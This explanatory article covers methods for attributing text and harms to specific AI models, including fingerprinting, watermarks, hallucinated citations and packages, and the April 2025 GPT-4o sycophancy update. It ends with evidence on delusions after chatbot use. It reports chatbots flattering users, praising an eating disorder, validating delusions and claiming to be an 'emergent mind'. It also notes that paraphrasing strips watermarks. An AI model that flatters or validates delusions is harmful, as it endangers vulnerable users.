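To identify a particular model, researchers look for its fingerprint, a statistical pattern in its outputs. They collect text from several models, train a classifier to tell the models apart, and test it on text not used in training.

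Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, traced text to five families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama, and Mistral. They adapted a separate copy of a small open model to text from each family. For a new passage, they calculated each word's probability under each adapted copy, limited how much any single word could count, and picked the family that fit best. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, compared eight models from different families, then made the task harder by rewriting the text.

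| Test | Study | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same versions and kinds of writing as in training | Ko and colleagues | 99.7% | 20% |
| New kinds of writing | Ko and colleagues | 98.0% | 20% |
| Newer versions of the models | Ko and colleagues | 84.3% | 20% |
| Newer versions and new kinds of writing | Ko and colleagues | 74.3% | 20% |
| Unedited answers | Modarres and colleagues | 81% | 12.5% |
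| Answers that another model has paraphrased | Modarres and colleagues | 72% | 12.5% |
| Paraphrased answers without formatting, punctuation or opening and closing words | Modarres and colleagues | 56% | 12.5% |
| Telling two Llama models apart | Modarres and colleagues | 61% to 72% | 50% |

Investigators will rarely have the conditions that produced the results near 100%, because companies keep releasing new model versions and people edit what they paste. The effect of paraphrasing on accuracy varies widely between studies. In *When New Generators Arrive* (2026), paraphrasing reduced accuracy among five generators from 90% to 26%, although training the classifier to withstand rewriting raised it to 60%. For scientific abstracts that people wrote and a model then polished, *Beyond Via* (2026) reports 80% to 90% accuracy with two candidate models but only about 60% with four.

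Test-set accuracy can also mislead because test sets usually contain the same number of texts from each family. Suppose a classifier is right 74.3% of the time, its errors fall evenly on the other four families, and Mistral's models wrote 2% of the texts in circulation. It will correctly label 1.5% of all texts as Mistral's and wrongly label another 6.3% as Mistral's. A text the classifier labels as Mistral's therefore has only about a 19% chance of being Mistral's.

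Classifiers are worse at telling apart models from the same family. An investigator would need to make that distinction to link an effect to one version of a model. The Llama results are not far above guessing, and *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 59.8% accuracy across all the models it tested from one family.

Distillation, or training on another model's output, poses a different problem because the new model can inherit the old one's style. Ko and colleagues tested six models whose developers had said which family they distilled from. In every case, their method attributed most of the model's texts to the "teacher" rather than to the model that wrote them. It also attributed 85% of texts from Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, to Claude, and 91% of texts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. Neither has a publicly established teacher, so these results show resemblance but not necessarily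 distillation. Either way, an investigator who considered only the three big American families could blame the wrong company. A separate check for texts that fit none of the three families flagged at most 0.4% of the texts from these models.

Investigators of food poisoning outbreaks use the same idea to match bacteria. Laboratories read the genomes of bacteria from patients and compare them with one another and with those of bacteria from suspect foods. If two genomes differ in only a few places, the bacteria probably share a recent ancestor, so patients in different states may have eaten the same product. Investigators still need interviews and purchase records to show which product it was. Matching genomes is more reliable than matching text because a *Salmonella* genome has nearly five million letters and changes slowly, while a 200-word passage has about 1,200 characters and anyone can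 rewrite it in seconds.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

Companies can make their models' text easier to identify by marking it as the model writes. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make these marks machine-readable (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic now uses a version of it in Claude.

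Several words often fit equally well, and a model normally picks one using a random number. The watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. The reader sees nothing unusual, but someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the word choices match them more often than they would by chance.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. When they set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked passages, it found the mark in 39% of marked passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and in 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. It did little better than chance on computer code, because code leaves the model fewer choices. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies' own systems do better.

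In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), the SynthID detector recognised only 20% of watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones. A positive result was therefore less than four times as likely for watermarked text as for unmarked text, which makes it poor evidence on its own. Paraphrasing erased the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had found it.

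According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), even a genuine mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. Claude's translations also carry the mark. If Claude translated a leaflet with a dangerous dosing error, the translation would be marked even though the error was in the original.

Each company has its own key, so an investigator would have to approach them one by one. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, the media and independent researchers, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The published form of SynthID-Text also carries no message, so it can't be used to identify the model version. Nemecek and colleagues note that other watermarks can carry a message that includes the model version, which would be very useful for tracing a faulty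 release.

A distilled model doesn't have its teacher's key, so it shouldn't reproduce the watermark reliably, even if it picks up the teacher's style. If a long, apparently unedited passage reads like Claude but has no Claude watermark, a model trained on Claude's output becomes a more plausible source, as does a Claude model that predates the watermark.

Anthropic attaches signed metadata to images and some other files, recording that Claude made or processed them. The cryptographic signature should be very hard to forge, and a distilled model couldn't copy it. But the metadata is lost if someone takes a screenshot or converts the file to another format, and it can't be used to trace text copied out of a chat.

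### Invented citations and software packages

Some errors are distinctive enough to be evidence that a model wrote the text. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and a federal judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The source was easy to identify because one of the lawyers said he had used ChatGPT.

Researchers rarely volunteer this in their papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study by Topaz and colleagues that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with invented citations from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them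 from 2025. Like the excess words, these increases point to chatbots in general.

Models differ in how often they invent references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references were entirely fabricated, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. If people asked both models for the same number of references, an invented one would be about three times as likely to come from GPT-3.5 as from GPT-4. The title of an invented reference could be much stronger evidence of which model produced it.

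Software provides the best data on this. Programmers install packages by name from public registries, and chatbots sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name, fill the package with malicious code, and wait for people to install it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models the same set of about 40,000 prompts. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned didn't exist.

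The five models invented 2,282 different names, 104 of which came from all five. On average, two models shared about 22% of the names that either one invented. Churilov cites an earlier study of 16 models in which 81% of invented names came from only one model. Many of these names could therefore help to identify a model, although Churilov ran each prompt only once on each model, and more runs would probably have revealed more overlap.

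The 104 shared names would be poor evidence against any one company. Churilov suggests that several companies may have trained their models on the same tutorials, which used these wrong names for packages. As with the correlated errors in hiring, overlap between two models doesn't reliably show that the same company made them. Two Claude models overlapped by only 18%, while DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini overlapped by 34%.

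Investigators also have to check that apparent errors are actually errors. Churilov first reported 127 names common to all five models, but 26 of them turned out to come from correct code that used a different name for a real package. A loose case definition causes the same kind of problem in an outbreak investigation.

### Asking each model the same question

Suppose several lawyers cite the same non-existent court decision and none will say where they found it. An investigator can reconstruct the question they probably asked, put it to each candidate model many times in fresh conversations, and count how often each one produces that decision. Several wordings are worth trying, with web search on and off, since the wording and the search setting could each change the answer.

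Say model A gives this wrong answer in 30% of runs and model B in 2%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says how much this should change the investigator's mind:

odds for A after the evidence = odds for A before it × (30% / 2%) = odds before × 15

One case therefore favours A by 15 to 1. The odds before the evidence should reflect how many people ask each model this kind of question:

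| A's share of such questions | Odds before (A to B) | Odds after | Probability that A was the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 15 to 9 | 63% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 15 to 19 | 44% |

If few enough people use A, B is still the more likely source, even though B makes the mistake far less often. The table also assumes that the answer came from one of these two models. If the real source was something else, such as a third model or a human's old typing error, the calculation will assign a high probability to the wrong source.

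The ratio of 15 is an estimate. If B gave the wrong answer twice in 100 runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so even if A's 30% were exact, the ratio could be as low as 4 or as high as 125. With 20 wrong answers in 1,000 runs, the ratio's range narrows to about 10 to 25. If B never gives the wrong answer in 100 runs, its rate could still be as high as 3%, so the investigator can't rule B out.

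If ten lawyers each asked the same model separately, the combined evidence favours A by 15¹⁰ to 1, or more than 500 billion to 1. The only real doubts left are about the assumptions, such as whether the investigator used the right prompt.

But suppose one person asked a chatbot, put the answer on a web page, and all ten lawyers copied it from there. A model then had to make the mistake only once. If *c* is the chance that ten lawyers would copy a page containing the error, the chance of seeing all ten cases is 0.30 × *c* if A wrote the answer and 0.02 × *c* if B did. The *c* cancels out, so the ratio is still 15, the same as for a single case.

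Investigators would therefore need to ask each person where they found the citation, and look for the earliest place it appeared. A web page can also distort the test, because any chatbot that searches the web may find the page and repeat the false citation. Model B, for example, might have given the citation 2% of the time before the page went up and 30% afterwards.

The same test could compare two releases of one model, if the company still offers the old one. Even then, the investigator may not get the version they ask for. Churilov asked for DeepSeek's model under a name that nominally meant V3.2, but the model was listed as V4-Flash in records from the same period.

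Repeated questioning works best for arbitrary errors, such as a made-up court case. Many harmful replies are much less distinctive. If model A praises a reckless plan in 30% of runs and model B does so in 20%, one case favours A by only 1.5 to 1, and it would take about seven independent cases to match the evidence from a single invented citation. The praise may also depend on days of earlier conversation, as it may have for the London patient.

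## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a faulty version with known dates

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version a few days later because it flattered users too much. The company has published the dates and admitted the fault, so investigators know when the model's behaviour changed. They would still have to find out whether the flattery made anyone ill, which is very hard to measure because the update was live so briefly.

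### What went wrong

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI didn't say how much each change contributed.

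Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the pre-release tests tracked. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

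Users soon noticed the change. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote slogans celebrating hunger. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

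People tend to like sycophantic answers, which probably helps explain the A/B test. In one of three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or didn't. Those who got the endorsing chatbot came away about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. A company that judges a new version by ratings and repeat use could therefore mistake sycophancy for an improvement.

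Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models from several companies on Reddit posts by people who, according to other users, had behaved badly. On average, the models affirmed the posters' actions in 51% of cases. Sycophancy is therefore partly a class effect, and the April update made an existing problem worse. Comparing the update with the previous version can measure only the harm from the added sycophancy.

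### Why the dates help

OpenAI's second account gives enough detail to reconstruct which version people had.

| Date in 2025 | What ChatGPT users had |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version of GPT-4o, apart from a few users in the A/B test |
| Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April | A mixture, as OpenAI released the update |
| Saturday 26 and most of Sunday 27 April | The update |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | The update, with new standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
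| Monday 28 April, for about 24 hours | A mixture, as OpenAI restored the earlier version |
| Afterwards | The earlier version |

Becoming ill may lead people to turn to a chatbot, but that can't explain a change that begins when a company replaces the model for everyone. OpenAI had expected the update's effects to be subtle and hadn't announced it, so most users didn't know about it. People who noticed something odd in the first day or two were unlikely to be responding to publicity about a new version.

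OpenAI's return to the earlier version also helps in tracing harms. If a harm rose when the update was released and fell when it was withdrawn, a gradual trend would be a poor explanation. The withdrawal resembles stopping a drug to see whether a patient's symptoms fade, except that it affected hundreds of millions of people at once.

The dates are still less precise than they look. All users had the original form of the update for only about two days, and someone who used ChatGPT on 24 or 28 April could have had either version. Investigators would need account records to tell which. Without them, they could exclude 24 and 28 April, but they would lose much of an already short period.

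### Three ways to study a dated change

The simplest method is an interrupted time series. Investigators measure an outcome repeatedly before the change, project the pattern forward, and compare the projection with what happened. Suppose a group of hospitals normally sees 100 psychiatric emergencies a day. Over the four days the update was live, they would expect 400, and chance alone would rarely take the total below about 360 or above about 440. If they saw 520 in those four days and then returned to 100 a day, something other than chance probably caused the rise.

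To attribute a change in admissions to the update, the hospitals would have to assume that the earlier pattern would otherwise have continued. The faulty version was live over a weekend, when fewer people may go to a clinic, so the hospitals should compare those days with the same days in other weeks. They would also need to check for other events on those dates, such as a holiday or a change in how they recorded admissions.

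A difference-in-differences study adds a comparison group. Take these invented rates of psychiatric emergencies per million users:

| | Before the update | During the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| Users of other chatbots | 40 | 46 | +6 |

The estimated effect is 15 − 6, or 9 extra emergencies per million ChatGPT users. The two groups can start at different rates, but investigators have to assume parallel trends, meaning that without the update, the ChatGPT users' rate would also have risen by 6. If it would instead have risen by 15%, the same percentage as the other group's, it would have reached 57.5, and the estimated effect would be 7.5.

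Finding a good comparison group would be difficult. Many people use several chatbots, so some users of other chatbots would also have used the faulty version of ChatGPT, which would make its effect look smaller. Some businesses build products on a fixed, older version of a model, so their customers would have missed the update, but people who ask a shop's chatbot about a refund are hardly comparable with people who talk to ChatGPT for hours at night.

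An A/B test solves the comparison problem if the company assigns users at random, as the rofecoxib trials did with patients. Investigators still have to assume that people stay on their assigned version and that one group's experience doesn't affect the other's. The second assumption could fail if people share ChatGPT's answers with friends.

The larger problem was that OpenAI's A/B tests measure ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, none of which would show that someone had stopped sleeping or gone into hospital. If OpenAI kept the list of who received which version, researchers could in principle link it to health records, although getting access to both would be difficult.

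Such a test would also need to be large. Suppose a company gives an update to 5 million people for two weeks and compares them with 5 million others who don't get it. If 30 people in 100,000 have a first psychotic episode each year and the update has no effect, each group would have about 58 episodes during the test. A test of that size could reliably detect a 60% increase in risk, but not a 10% one.

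### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The early spread of Facebook shows how much a staggered release can reveal about mental health. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other colleges over the next two and a half years. Students needed a verified college email address, so they couldn't join until Facebook opened to their college. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined Facebook's start dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey.

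The core of their model is:

student's outcome = college group's usual level + survey period's usual level + β × (1 if the college had Facebook, 0 if not) + other characteristics

The first term accounts for lasting differences between colleges, such as some having richer students than others, and the second for changes that affect all students, such as a recession. β is the estimated effect of Facebook's arrival after accounting for both.

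An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25% to 27% of students, a relative risk of 1.08. They could detect such a small effect because they had a large survey, a common outcome and an exposure that lasted for years.

The colleges that got Facebook first were more selective, and their students already had worse mental health. A constant difference doesn't bias the result, but the result would be biased if mental health at those colleges had already been getting worse faster. Braghieri and colleagues therefore checked the result with a separate trend for each group of colleges. They also compared students at the same college, surveyed at the same time, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. That comparison doesn't depend on trends being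 parallel across colleges.

Students weren't asked whether they used Facebook. This matters less than it might seem, because about 85% of students at colleges with access had joined by September 2005, and comparing colleges avoids the problem that unhappy students might use Facebook more. More serious limitations are that students reported their own symptoms and that, on average, only 37% of those invited responded. The results may also not apply to other age groups or later versions of Facebook. Still, the study provides much stronger evidence than a correlation between time online and depression.

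If OpenAI had released the April update to one group of countries at a time over several months, researchers could have used a similar design. But the release took two days, about as long as the typical uncertainty in Braghieri and colleagues' start dates.

### Outages and bans

Sudden losses of access are another kind of natural experiment. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a study that found a significant fall in stock trading during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just published news. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He compares trading during 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024 with trading in the same stock at the same time of day over the previous five trading days, since trading is busier at some hours than at others.

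Economists have also used Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to study software developers' productivity. Both kinds of event are useful because individual users didn't choose their timing. But they remove the whole product, so they can't show whether one version is worse than another. People can also switch to a competitor.

Stock trades happen in seconds, so even a short outage can measurably change trading, but few illnesses respond that quickly. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examined Reddit discussions of a December 2024 outage for signs of emotional attachment and dependence, but people who posted about it probably missed ChatGPT more than most users did.

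### How many episodes could four days produce?

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI. Suppose they all had the update for four days, and again assume 30 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year. This is much lower than the 0.2% a year in the invented town, and real rates vary with age and place. Even if the update were harmless, the number of first episodes expected among its users would be:

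500,000,000 × (4 / 365) × (30 / 100,000) ≈ 1,640

So coincidence alone would produce plenty of people who fell ill while using the faulty version, many of them perhaps with alarming chat logs.

Nobody has health records for all 500 million users. Among one million, the expected number of episodes is only about three. The last column of this table shows the smallest relative risk that investigators could detect with 80% power:

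| Users whose records investigators have | Episodes expected in four days | Smallest detectable relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1,640 | 1.07 |
| 10 million | 33 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 3.3 | 3.1 |

With a million users, investigators would need at least eight episodes to rule out chance, so the update would have to roughly triple the risk to be detected. The figures are also optimistic because they depend on knowing the baseline rate exactly. If that rate could be 10% higher or lower than investigators think, even a complete worldwide count couldn't reliably reveal a 7% increase.

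An increase confined to a small share of users would be even harder to detect. If the update doubled the risk for 1% of users and didn't affect the rest, it would cause about 16 extra episodes worldwide, while chance alone could easily change the total by 80.

The calculation also assumes that people fall ill immediately. According to *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), delusions linked to chatbots often develop over hundreds or thousands of exchanges. Someone might start to believe something strange in April, stop sleeping in May and first see a doctor in June.

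Suppose the update caused 1,640 extra episodes, as many as would have happened anyway in those four days. If they all appeared immediately, the four-day count would double. If doctors diagnosed them evenly over the next 90 days, they would be added to about 37,000 ordinary episodes, an increase of 4.4%. Among a million users, there would be three extra cases on top of 74. Knowing exactly when the update started and ended would no longer help much, because the diagnoses would be spread over three months.

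Hospital counts of "AI psychosis" are far too small for this purpose. Bergson and colleagues found 28 cases, an average of about one every six weeks, or a tenth of a case in four days.

An outcome that is more common and appears sooner would work better. Nicholls and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. At that rate, a million users would include about 700 such people in a week, and investigators could detect an increase of about 11%. However, a more flattering model might encourage people to write more messages, which would give the detection system more chances to flag them even if they were no more ill than before.

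A longer exposure would also help. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, and a study of a million people who lost access could compare the year before with the year after. If the change had no effect, there would be about 300 first episodes in each year, enough to detect a difference of about a quarter. But OpenAI had already released GPT-5 in August 2025 and brought GPT-4o back after complaints, so many of those still using GPT-4o in 2026 had presumably chosen it, perhaps because they were attached to it. Losing it might have distressed some of them, which could hide any benefit of stopping.

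### Do different versions behave differently?

Because illnesses are so difficult to count, researchers have more often tested the models' responses. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages that someone with psychosis might send, and a similar message without the psychotic content for each. They sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated how appropriate the answers were without knowing which version had produced them.

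| Version | Odds ratio for a less appropriate answer to a psychotic message | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid) | 9.1 | 4.2 to 21.0 |
| GPT-4o (paid) | 14.2 | 6.1 to 37.2 |
| Free version | 43.4 | 18.4 to 112.8 |

All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages, but the evidence for differences between them is weaker. The intervals for GPT-5 and GPT-4o overlap widely, and in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026), Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, says they found no statistical difference between the two. In a direct comparison, the paid GPT-5 did perform better than the free version. Each version's odds ratio also depends on how well it answered the ordinary messages, so a version that answered those badly would have a lower ratio without being any safer for someone with psychosis.

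Shen and colleagues sent each message in a new conversation, whereas the patients psychiatrists have described often talked to chatbots for days. Nicholls and colleagues tested the effect of a long conversation history. One researcher played a depressed and withdrawn man who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation, and held a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team then sent the same test messages to five models after giving them none of that conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it. Raters scored the answers from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

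| Model | Company | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | OpenAI | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The two OpenAI models are in different halves of the table, so the company's name alone is a poor guide to how a model will behave. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with partial history and 2.12 with the full history. It said it had no emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but described itself as an "emergent mind" when it had the full history. The same history made Claude and GPT-5.2 respond more safely, so a test that used only single messages would have missed much of the difference between models.

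Nicholls and colleagues generated only one answer for almost every combination of model, history and message, and based all the conversations on one fictional case. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) provides some support from a different experiment. It compares conversations in which a distressed user has delusions with ones in which the user does not, and reports that the choice of model was the strongest predictor of a safety failure. Every model failed less than 6% of the time when the user was distressed but not delusional. Differences between models appeared only when the user had delusions.

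How researchers reach a model also affects their results. Most send messages through an API, a connection meant for programmers, because it is faster than using the website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some through the API and some by copying messages into ChatGPT by hand. On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as it did on the website and suggested outside help one-fortieth as often.

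Kirgis and colleagues then compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with those of an earlier test from August. Both tests used the same model name and the same 14 opening messages. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, but by October helpful behaviour was far more common. An investigator who tested "GPT-5" in October to explain an illness in August could have ruled out the August version based on how the October version behaved.

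That problem also limits what these studies can show about the April update. Nicholls and colleagues used GPT-4o's original release from May 2024. Shen and colleagues ran their GPT-4o tests months after OpenAI had withdrawn the faulty version, as did Kirgis and colleagues. Their results make it plausible that some versions of GPT-4o were unusually risky for people with delusions. To measure how much worse the April version was, researchers would need OpenAI to make it available again under controlled conditions.

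### From a harmful answer to harm

Suppose researchers obtained the April version and found that it gave dangerous answers to 60% of delusional messages, compared with 20% for the previous version. They still wouldn't know how many people it had harmed. That also depends on how many users sent such messages, how many believed or acted on the answers, and what would have happened to them otherwise.

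OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 350,000 people out of 500 million users. If each had sent one delusional message, the April version would have given dangerous answers to 210,000 of them and the earlier version to 70,000, a difference of 140,000 people. The laboratory result doesn't show how many of those 140,000 went into hospital because of the answer. The update caused 1,400 admissions if it was one in 100, but only one or two if it was one in 100,000.

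The test messages may also be unrepresentative. Researchers choose difficult cases to find failures, so a model could do badly on them but help many people with ordinary worries. A model could also pass every test and still do harm in conversations that nobody thought to simulate.

Experiments on people can fill part of this gap. Cheng and colleagues measured how flattery changed people's judgement, but they studied how participants felt about a conflict after one brief conversation, and compared flattery with disapproval rather than with a neutral answer. It would be unethical to give people at risk of psychosis a model expected to reinforce their delusions, so for serious illness, investigators will have to rely mainly on what happens to people who were already using chatbots.

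## Delusions after chatbot use: what case reports and hospital records show

The evidence on people who became delusional while using chatbots comes from case reports, a support group's survey, hospital notes and a few sets of chat logs. It makes it likely that chatbots strengthen delusions in some people who are already becoming ill. The evidence that chatbots make psychosis more common is much weaker, and the case counts don't show that ChatGPT or GPT-4o is more harmful than other chatbots or models.

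### One patient, two episodes

Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman in San Francisco who became psychotic twice, about three months apart, and was using ChatGPT heavily both times. She was a medical professional who understood how language models work. Before the first episode, she had never had psychosis or mania, but she had depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took an antidepressant and methylphenidate, a stimulant.

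She started using GPT-4o after a long stretch on call with too little sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him. But during another sleepless night, it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and that she wasn't crazy but "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

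She recovered within a week, went back to ChatGPT after her discharge, and relapsed. With a drug, a return of symptoms after re-exposure can be strong evidence. In her case, several other things had changed as well:

| | Before the first episode | In hospital | Before the relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, heavy use | Not reported | GPT-5, heavy use |
| Sleep | Very little | Sedative as needed | Little, because of air travel |
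| Methylphenidate | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |

Lack of sleep and stimulants are both plausible causes of psychosis, and stopping an antipsychotic so soon could explain a relapse. The chatbot may also have contributed, since it was new and she had presumably worked long shifts on methylphenidate before without becoming psychotic. But she first asked about her brother's AI after losing sleep, so the question may already have been a symptom.

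Pierre and colleagues read the patient's chat logs and concluded that ChatGPT had clearly helped to form her delusions before the first admission. The second time, her delusions arose largely without its encouragement, and she had found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate". The researchers accept that this supports a more coincidental role for the chatbot. The logs are good evidence of how her delusion took shape, but they can't show whether she would have become psychotic that week without ChatGPT.

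### A support group's 185 accounts

The Human Line Project is a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them or their relatives. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it collected accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

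A pair of clinicians read each account, and they judged that 102 of the accounts (55%) described delusions. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. More than half of all the accounts mentioned social isolation, about one in six mentioned losing a job, and four relatives or friends reported a suicide. The clinicians often disagreed about what counted as a delusion (kappa 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because they couldn't always tell from a short account how firmly someone held a belief.

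Everyone who filled in the form did so to report harm. Their accounts help describe such harm, but without non-users for comparison, they can't show whether it is more common among chatbot users. Morrin and colleagues could not verify diagnoses, and they call their findings preliminary signal detection.

### Two searches of hospital records

Hospital records avoid one of these problems, because patients don't have to come forward to report harm. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions were the main problem in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six,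 and eating disorders in five.

The same notes described 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. ChatGPT was the only product name in the search, so the Danish data can't be used to compare products.

Bergson and colleagues used a narrower case definition in their study of patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched patient notes for AI-related words, kept only the 73 patients with a psychotic disorder, and grouped them by how AI came up in the notes. In 28 cases, chatbot use had worsened the psychosis. Another 17 patients had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

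| | Human Line Project | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Aug 2025 to Feb 2026 | Sept 2022 to June 2025 | Dec 2022 to April 2026 |
| Starting point | 237 survey responses | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 215,712 patients in mental health care |
| What made someone a case | They or someone close to them reported harm | Notes suggested that chatbot use may have worsened any psychiatric problem | Notes indicated that chatbot use had worsened psychosis |
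| Cases | 185, including 102 with delusions | 38, including 11 with delusions | 28 |

Seventeen of Vanderbilt's 28 AI psychosis patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users (18%), an odds ratio of about 7. The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in only three of the 28 patients. In 18 they thought it had amplified existing symptoms, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication before, so the high share of first episodes doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots made healthy people ill. Clinicians may also ask a new patient more about recent changes, but put a relapse down to the illness if someone has had schizophrenia for ten years.

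Bergson and colleagues write that their Vanderbilt figure of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the two percentages measure different things. The Vanderbilt figure is the share of psychiatric patients, including people who never use chatbots, whose clinicians recorded harm from a chatbot at some point in more than three years. OpenAI's is the share of users in one week whose messages showed possible signs of illness, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt figure also depends heavily on the denominator. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the same 28 cases would be 0.26% of that group. The Danish figure is also 0.07%, but its match with OpenAI's estimate is no better evidence that the findings agree.

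### Is ChatGPT named too often?

ChatGPT appears in 126 of the 185 Human Line Project accounts, or 68%. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the figure may simply reflect ChatGPT's market share.

Estimates of that share vary. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT at about 76% of worldwide web traffic to generative AI services in mid-2025. By mid-January 2026, the share had fallen to 64.6%, according to PPC Land (2026). Most of the accounts came from North America, and in the US ChatGPT had 66% of chatbot traffic in November 2025, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reports a much lower share of the mobile app market, 45.3% in January 2026, down from 69.1% a year earlier.

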